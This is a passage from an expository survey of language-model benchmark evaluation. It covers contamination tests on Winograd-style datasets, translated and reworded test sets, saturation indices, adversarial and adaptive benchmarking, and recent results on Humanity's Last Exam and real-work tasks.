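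Both models do better on the matched items in every row. Emami and colleagues mark these differences as statistically significant, but none is significant in an ordinary chi-squared test on the counts. Each gap is between about 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors. Combined, BERT's three gaps come to a little over two standard errors, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WNLI's training set, which comes largely from the same public schemas as WSC273. Their search for matches included that set, which is why 252 of the 273 items had a match. RoBERTa had probably trained on most of these sentences with their answers, so its overall score of 91.2% on WSC273 is very weak evidence about leaks from the web.

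Emami and colleagues also built a test from text that was not in the usual training collections. KnowRef-60K has 64,301 sentences from Reddit comments, in which human annotators marked what each pronoun refers to. In one, a commenter compares two baseball players, Gordon and Joseph, and complains that nobody gives "him" credit, meaning Gordon, the better player. BERT scored 67.9% on the test set and RoBERTa 76.6%, and matches with the training text made little or no difference. BERT's score is 3.5 points below its 71.4% on WSC273. RoBERTa's is nearly 15 points below its own WSC273 score, but much of that gap may come from its training on the public schemas, and the Reddit sentences are also longer and less tidy. Because Reddit comments are public, the test will lose its protection against overlap once someone trains a model on them.

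### Asking a model to finish a test item

All of these methods require the training text, which companies often keep private. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tried to detect contamination from a model's answers alone. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, including WNLI. For WNLI, their most accurate method works like this:

1. Pick ten items at random from the training set or the development set.
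2. Give the model an item's premise and label, name the dataset and the set, and ask for the hypothesis exactly as it appears there.
3. Ask GPT-4 to compare each answer with the real hypothesis and judge whether they match exactly, nearly or not at all. The request includes a few examples that people have already judged.
4. Flag the whole set as contaminated if the ten answers include at least one exact match or at least two near matches.

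One item, labeled "entailment", describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top". When the request named the dataset, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matches the real hypothesis word for word. When the request did not name the dataset, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence saying that the cat was at the top of the tree after the dog had chased it.

Golchin and Surdeanu's method flagged WNLI's training and development sets for GPT-4, which produced exact matches for both, but flagged neither for GPT-3.5. They list WNLI among the "test partitions" that GPT-4 had seen, but the items they used came from the development set. The finding therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the test items behind the leaderboard scores.

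They also measured how closely the answers matched the real hypotheses with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words in the same order:

| | Dataset not named | Dataset named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, training set | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, development set | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5, training set | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, development set | 0.32 | 0.42 |

All four increases are statistically significant. GPT-3.5 would also count as contaminated by this measure, but two human experts read its answers and found too few matches to flag either set.

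WNLI is an awkward dataset for this kind of test because each hypothesis repeats the clause containing the pronoun, with a noun in the pronoun's place. A model that had learned this rule could produce "The cat waited at the top" from the premise and the label without having been trained on the item. Many papers and web pages describe the rule, so naming the dataset might prompt the model to follow it. GPT-4 was probably trained on many of the public schemas, since they are widely available on the web, but an exact match on a WNLI hypothesis is fairly weak evidence that it was. Giving the model half of a premise and asking for the rest would be a stricter test.

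Golchin and Surdeanu report an accuracy of 92% to 100% for the method, which means that it agreed with the human experts on 13 of 14 sets for GPT-3.5 and all 14 for GPT-4. Because the experts judged the same answers by the same rule, this shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match about as well as a person can. It does not show how often a match means that the model trained on the data.

In another experiment, Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had shown no sign of having been trained on. Afterwards it reproduced at least one item from each. For example, it completed an item about Jupiter's moons with the exact sentence "Jupiter has twelve moons." So the method can detect recent, deliberate training. A page that appeared only once, long before the end of pretraining, may be much harder to detect. Golchin and Surdeanu had no data that they knew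 was absent from GPT-4's training set, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown.

A negative result proves even less. If a model can reproduce a share *r* of the items in a set, the chance that ten random items include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>

This is 65% if the model can reproduce a tenth of the items, and 40% if it can reproduce a twentieth. A model may also refuse to recite text it has memorised. An earlier method was to ask ChatGPT to print the first items of a dataset. With GPT-4, the results were inconclusive for all 14 datasets, probably because filters stopped it from copying protected text.

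### Rewording the questions

A more direct way to test whether leaks raise scores is to change the questions and see if the scores fall. *WinoWhat* (2025) does this with WinoGrande's development set, using five language models to draft new versions of each sentence with the blank at the end. The team chose the best drafts and corrected 433 by hand. The team also reworded 100 public Winograd schemas and 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers Sakaguchi and colleagues had kept private.

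The team tested 18 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. These are the averages of their scores:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Public Winograd schemas (100) | 82 | 58 |
| WinoGrande test set (100) | 68 | 59 |
| WinoGrande development set | 68 | 58 |

The models' 14-point advantage on the public schemas disappeared when the wording changed. This would be expected if they had memorised the famous sentences, but it also fits other explanations, such as the models relying on associations between particular words that the new versions broke up.

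Memorisation can't easily explain the fall on WinoGrande. The team found none of WinoGrande's development questions in The Pile, which the Pythia models had trained on, yet the largest Pythia model still dropped from 63% to 52%. RedPajama contained 22 of the 1,267 questions, all quoted as examples in academic papers. Meta's first LLaMA models, which had trained on this text, did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest, though 22 questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

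A change in scoring may account for much of the drop. For the original questions, *WinoWhat* used Trinh and Le's partial score, the probability of the words after the chosen noun. The reworded questions have no words after the noun, so it used the probability of the noun itself. Like Trinh and Le's full score, this favours common nouns whatever the sentence means. *WinoWhat* presents the new method as a better measure but accepts that it could explain the drop.

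The testing method can change a model's score by more than rewording the questions does on average. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original development questions in these experiments, less than a version with a third as many parameters, but Google had reported 83.7% for it on WinoGrande.

### Newly translated questions and recent scores

A translation changes every word of a question but keeps the reasoning it requires. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, had translators put all 1,767 WinoGrande test questions into Estonian. They gave the people Estonian names and adapted 53 questions to local life. In one, a woman in the desert who often sees cactuses became a woman on an island who often sees junipers. They then gave several models the English and Estonian versions, with three solved examples each time:

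| Model | English | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 54.2 |

Sakaguchi and colleagues had measured human accuracy in English at 94.0%. Two people who answered the Estonian questions scored 95% and 92%.

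The table does not rank the models fairly. Claude ran in its default thinking mode, which lets it reason before it answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason only briefly and GPT-5 could not reason at all. GPT-5's score of 83.5% therefore probably understates what it can do.

Claude's score came much sooner than some researchers had expected. In 2022, Li and colleagues estimated from an older family of models, Gopher, that a model of that kind would need at least 2 quadrillion parameters to match people on WinoGrande (cited in Porada, 2025, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*). That is about 5,000 times as many as the largest Llama model in the table.

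The Estonian results are good evidence that the commercial models weren't relying on memorised sentences. The first five models in the table averaged 88.2% in English and 87.8% in Estonian. A model that had memorised the English questions could in principle recognise the same situation in another language, but it would be surprising if its score barely fell. The open models' results are harder to interpret. The four larger ones scored 5.5 points lower in Estonian on average, which could reflect some memorising of the English or, more likely, weaker Estonian.

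Mistakes in WinoGrande provide a separate check for memorisation. While translating the test into Estonian, Ojastu and colleagues found 89 questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. A model that had memorised the official answers would do as well on these as on the others, but the four larger open models agreed with the official English answers on only 56.5% of them, compared with 81.3% of the ordinary questions. After the translators fixed the mistakes, the models got 73.0% of the Estonian versions right, close to their 74.7% on the ordinary Estonian questions. These four models therefore do not seem to have memorised the official answers.

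The faulty questions also make the top scores harder to interpret. Claude got about 94 English questions wrong. If it disagreed with the official answer on half of the 89 faulty ones, faults in the test caused nearly half of its recorded errors.

New questions can contain errors, which may lower scores. When GPT-4o rather than people translated the test, the commercial models' average fell to 81.4%. A translator who checked the questions found that GPT-4o had changed the meaning of 15.2% of them. GPT-4.1, given much more detailed instructions, changed the meaning of 11.8%. In one GPT-4.1 translation, a dog that had bitten a cat became a dog that the cat had bitten, and the question no longer had a clear answer. A low score on new questions is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless someone has checked the questions carefully.

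### Pronouns in other kinds of text

Translated and reworded schemas still have two candidates and one difficult pronoun. Porada (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested whether success on Winograd schemas carries over to pronouns in ordinary text. One source of that text was OntoNotes, a large collection in which people have marked the words that refer to the same thing. Language models that did well on Winograd schemas did relatively poorly on some OntoNotes pronouns that researchers had considered easier. Combining a language model with a program trained specifically for pronoun resolution gave better results across the datasets.

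Some of those errors may be disagreements about what counts as coreference, which means words referring to the same thing. Porada's later thesis points out that datasets define it differently. A model can therefore lose marks for an answer that most readers would accept. The thesis cites a study by Gan and colleagues in which people often judged the models' answers correct even though the models' benchmark scores were low.

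Researchers have also begun to test uses of pronouns that the schemas leave out. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well language models and people can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. One of its hypotheses is that the best model will be significantly more accurate than the average person.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports how accurately ten open models handle "he", "she" and "they" under two conditions, which appear to be passages without and with a distracting sentence. Llama 3.1 70B drops from 90.4% in the first condition to 48.8% in the second, while Qwen 2.5 72B drops only from 93.2% to 82.0%. The two models are almost equally accurate in the first condition, so a test with only that condition would not have shown the 33-point difference between them in the second. The models are from 2024, and the results may not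 hold for newer ones.

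## How saturation is measured and delayed, 2021 to 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all get nearly the same score, which makes it of little use for comparing them. Saturation was common by 2021. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, noted that the top GLUE scores were close to or above the human ones on all nine tasks. SuperGLUE's organisers had asked other researchers to submit tasks in 2019, but rejected most of the submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of online workers. By 2021 the eight tasks they kept were effectively saturated too.

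### An index from the top five scores

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a way to put a number on saturation. They compare the gap between the best system and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce. With scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> as fractions and *n* test items,

SE = √( [*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / √*n* )

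R = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

Dividing by the square root of *n* is unusual, because an ordinary standard error divides by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate, but it makes 500 problems count as about 22. With the ordinary formula, the standard error for MATH-500 is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which they would call low.

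When they tried the ordinary formula on all their benchmarks, the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. So the index is fairly good for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but much less reliable for judging whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

### WNLI at an index of 1

In early 2019 the top systems all had 65.1 on WNLI. The gap is zero, so the index is 1, the highest possible value, for a task that none of them had done. These are the index values for WNLI's 146 items at three stages:

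| | First | Fifth | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 1.00 |
| July 2019, if the fifth system still had 65.1 | 90.4 | 65.1 | 0.09 |
| Later, if the top five lay between XLNet's July score and T5's | 94.5 | 90.4 | 0.86 |

The index is high in the top row because nobody had a working method at the start, and in the bottom row because most good systems had one by the end.

A definition of saturation therefore needs a ceiling, and the verbal definition from Akhtar and colleagues includes one. They call a benchmark saturated if the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest achievable level. If the top systems are indistinguishable but score below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, and they list faults in the benchmark among the possible causes. This second description fits WNLI in early 2019 well.

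The formula has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of it, which puts the leading system at the ceiling by definition. By that estimate, WNLI's ceiling in early 2019 was 65.1. They warn that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean a task is solved, but they still sort benchmarks by the index alone. They label LiveBench's saturation "very high" because its index is 0.99, although its top score is only about 79%, and then explain that the index probably reflects stagnation.

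They did not use human scores as the ceiling because many benchmarks have none, researchers measure them inconsistently, and systems can still differ above the human level. These are good reasons when one formula has to cover dozens of benchmarks, but a human score can be very informative for a single benchmark. People scored 95.9% on WNLI, so 65.1% was clearly not the limit. The majority-class baseline is an even easier check, since it requires only a count of the labels.

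Other definitions treat the WNLI case differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. This rule correctly excludes WNLI at 65.1%. But a fixed threshold ignores the spread of scores, so it would count a test as saturated if models scored anywhere from 81% to 99%, even though the test could still rank them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, defines saturation as a loss of range, "often but not always near a scale ceiling", and rejects a score threshold as a general rule.

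### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 benchmarks from 61 reports by large AI developers and added others to cover gaps. The set includes GLUE, SuperGLUE and WinoGrande. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and 0.9 or higher for 14.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had a high saturation index, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. They suggest that years of tuning against the same questions bring the top systems' scores closer together.

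The other consistent predictor was test set size, and larger sets were less saturated. This is partly because the formula includes *n* in the standard error, so the same five scores give a lower index on a larger test. Using more questions is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Much-cited benchmarks looked more saturated, but the correlation was weak after adjusting for age (0.22, p = 0.12). Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though crowdsourced ones tend to be older and the comparison is rough.

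Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. This is the most surprising finding and the least supported, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference.

An index built from published scores also depends on developers continuing to publish them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It cautions that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that the benchmark is saturated. But when scores are missing, the five best published scores may not belong to the five best systems.

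### Whether a plateau reveals a limit

In July 2026 Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index, with its formula unchanged, to Akhtar's data on code, maths and question answering and to seven writing benchmarks. The paper argues that every task has a ceiling that no model can exceed:

ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, because the question determines the answer, and much lower for a short story, because the request leaves most of the story open. More information about what the reader wants would raise the story's ceiling, but Majumdar argues that some of the uncertainty is a matter of taste and can't be removed.

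The maths benchmarks with a high index had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one had a high index. Majumdar reads this as a sign that the writing tasks have lower ceilings.

In early 2019, WNLI also had a high index and a low top score, but its top score then rose by 25 points in about two months. Scores can plateau because of a limit of the task, bad labels, odd scoring, or a method that nobody has tried yet, and the index doesn't show which of these is the cause. The index also may not suit writing tests, which often use judges' ratings, because Akhtar and colleagues say that such scores need a different estimate of error.

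Majumdar's reading is more convincing where there is separate evidence of a limit. Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, has a high index and a top score well below 100%. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 36% of its short-answer annotations differ significantly from the majority answer. A model probably can't match the official answers perfectly, though the limit may come from the labels rather than from the task of answering questions.

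### Four criteria for a better test

Bowman and Dahl wanted researchers to fix ordinary benchmarks before replacing them with something more elaborate. They proposed four criteria:

1. A clearly better score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The test has to cover the full range of language involved and contain few clues that give answers away.
2. The labels should be correct, and the makers should remove ambiguous items or allow more than one answer.
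3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference that matters.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward systems for having them.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria. WNLI does well on the second, reliable annotation, because people agreed with nearly all its labels. It does very badly on the third, statistical power, because one percentage point is only about one and a half items.

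The second criterion also affects comparisons with people. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and officials have said yes. A model can learn from the training set which answer annotators usually give, while a person taking the test just gives an opinion, so the model may score higher without understanding the sentence any better. In one study Bowman and Dahl cite, 20% of the examples from several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous.

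The third criterion becomes expensive to meet as scores approach 100%. Going from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a system's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand examples are enough to detect the first improvement, but that the second needs about a hundred times as many. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor nearer twelve, because scores also vary less near 100%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

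They offer less help with the first criterion, and say they know of no simple test for it. Five years later, *EvalSafetyGap* still lists construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to, among five things that determine how much a score can show. The others are saturation, contamination, sensitivity to prompt wording, and the use of models in the evaluation.

A benchmark can be unsaturated without being a valid measure of what models can do. WNLI was least saturated, according to its index, in July 2019, when much of the spread in scores came from how the task was formulated rather than from the models.

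### Writing questions that current models get wrong

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform of the same name where people write test questions against a live model. For natural language inference, a worker sees a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but the model will get wrong. The model answers immediately. Other people check the examples that fooled it, and the next round uses a stronger model, usually one trained on examples from the earlier rounds.

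These are the early results:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues took these error rates as clear evidence that language processing was "far from solved". But the workers were looking for mistakes, so the rates are a poor measure of how often the models fail on ordinary text. A better argument for the method is that models that scored over 90% on older inference tests scored no higher than 50% on two of the new rounds. The hate-speech model also improved over its four rounds and reached 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

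Examples that fool the model cost more to collect as models improve. An example from the first three inference rounds cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. In the later of those rounds, ordinary workers fooled the model less than one time in ten.

Bowman and Dahl objected that a model can score well on a test made only of an older model's mistakes by being different rather than better. Suppose the two models each get 10% of all possible questions wrong, but not the same 10%. The new model will look far better on this test, because the test leaves out most of the questions the new model gets wrong.

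Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLITE, the algorithm that filtered WinoGrande, and ran it with 18 models. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all models, but in smaller experiments, where people had written the tests against a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models at once, which should spread the disadvantage.

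Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much repeated rounds can achieve in principle. In their model, each round goes like this:

1. Researchers train a model that gets at most a small share ε of the current data wrong.
2. People find all the kinds of question that it gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these with the earlier data, and the next round begins.

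After three rounds, the three models vote. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong on the same question, and few of their errors overlap because each later model trained on the earlier ones' mistakes. If the starting data resembles the questions of interest, the error falls to the order of ε². When ε is 10%, that is 1%, up to a constant factor.

Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stop after that. For any number of rounds, there are cases where the error stays at the order of ε², because later models can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. Wrong labels make this worse. As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes are actually labeling errors, which accumulate in the data. A more complicated design, which nests whole sequences of rounds inside another, reduces the error to the order of ε³.

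These worst-case results describe how accurate models become when trained on such data. Training on a benchmark's data could stop improving models while the benchmark still ranked them correctly. But Kiela and colleagues had also worried about forgetting, and recommended testing models on every past round as well as the latest.

### Hidden and renewed questions

There is a real risk that models pretrained on web text will memorise test answers. Keeping the answers private makes this harder, but it can't stop scores from converging as models improve. WNLI's official test answers were private, and the top systems still came close to the human score.

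Renewing the questions has a similar limit. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new material over time, but their saturation indexes are 0.99 and 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues take LiveCodeBench's index as evidence that renewed benchmarks can saturate too. With the ordinary standard error, LiveBench's index is still 0.70, but LiveCodeBench's is almost zero because its top five scores differ by 3.9 points over 1,000 questions. So LiveBench seems to have stopped separating the best systems, while LiveCodeBench probably has not.

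### Choosing questions to suit the model

Most questions on an old benchmark tell you very little about a strong model, because it is almost certain to get them right. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed a solution from adaptive exams, which give each student questions of about the right difficulty. They assume that a model of ability θ gets a question right with probability

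*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. They estimated *a* and *b* for each question from the results of 102 language models. To test a new model, the program repeatedly picks the question with the most information at the current estimate of θ, and then updates the estimate:

information = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

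If *a* is 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right has an information value of 0.25. A question it has a 98% chance of getting right has less than a tenth of that value.

They tested this method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six models saved at many points during pretraining, and compared it with picking questions at random and counting correct answers:

| | Random, 10 questions | Fluid, 10 questions | Random, 500 questions | Fluid, 500 questions |
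|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between successive versions | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Correlation between score and amount of training | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The last row gives the paper's measure of saturation, a correlation that falls if a model keeps learning but its score stops rising. The method also avoids mislabelled questions, since they usually have low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

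The advantage in predicting rank nearly disappears with 500 questions, so much of the benefit comes from needing fewer questions. The experiments also used fairly small models, of 3 to 65 billion parameters, partway through training. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the program gives the same difficulty to all questions that none of the 102 models could answer, so it can't place a much stronger model accurately until someone refits it with newer results.

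The method would not have helped with WNLI in early 2019. If every system gives the same answer to every item, no item distinguishes one system from another, so the items' discrimination cannot be estimated.

### Looking at how models solve old questions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examines what can still be learned about models from questions that every good model answers correctly. Its experiments simulate saturation using past model releases. For each half-year, the researchers kept the questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict how well each newer model did on the harder questions, using only its correct solutions to the questions they had kept.

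The best method was to have a language model compare two solutions at a time. Its squared error averaged 0.26, about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. Predictions from simple properties such as length and writing style were not significantly more accurate than that assumption. Removing the models' written reasoning roughly tripled the error on coding, cybersecurity and science, so the method may be hard to use with commercial models whose developers keep that reasoning private.

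It was also unreliable over time. In maths and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten periods. Based on late-2024 models, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, the kind of sudden change people most want a test to detect.

### Humanity's Last Exam and real work

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time got 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The newer model had tools, so the comparison is uneven, but a rise of 66 points in 22 months is too large to dismiss.

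Akhtar and colleagues gave the exam an index of 0.22 and found no clear sign of saturation. Their figures are consistent with a top score of about 38%, so they describe the exam roughly halfway through that rise. The best and fifth-best systems were 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's score alone is not enough to determine whether the exam still separates the best models, because calculating the index also requires the fifth-best score.

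The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. At that level, a set of this size can reliably distinguish two models whose scores differ by about four points. But scores have much less room to rise than they had on the original exam in 2025, so the new set may soon be saturated.

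For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch's benchmark index, which combines results from many tests. But on the real tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model fully met the standard on any task.

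The tasks come from one organisation and the grades depend on human judgement, so the 17 points may not hold for other kinds of work. Models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses matter little on a question with one short answer. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using models to grade other models.
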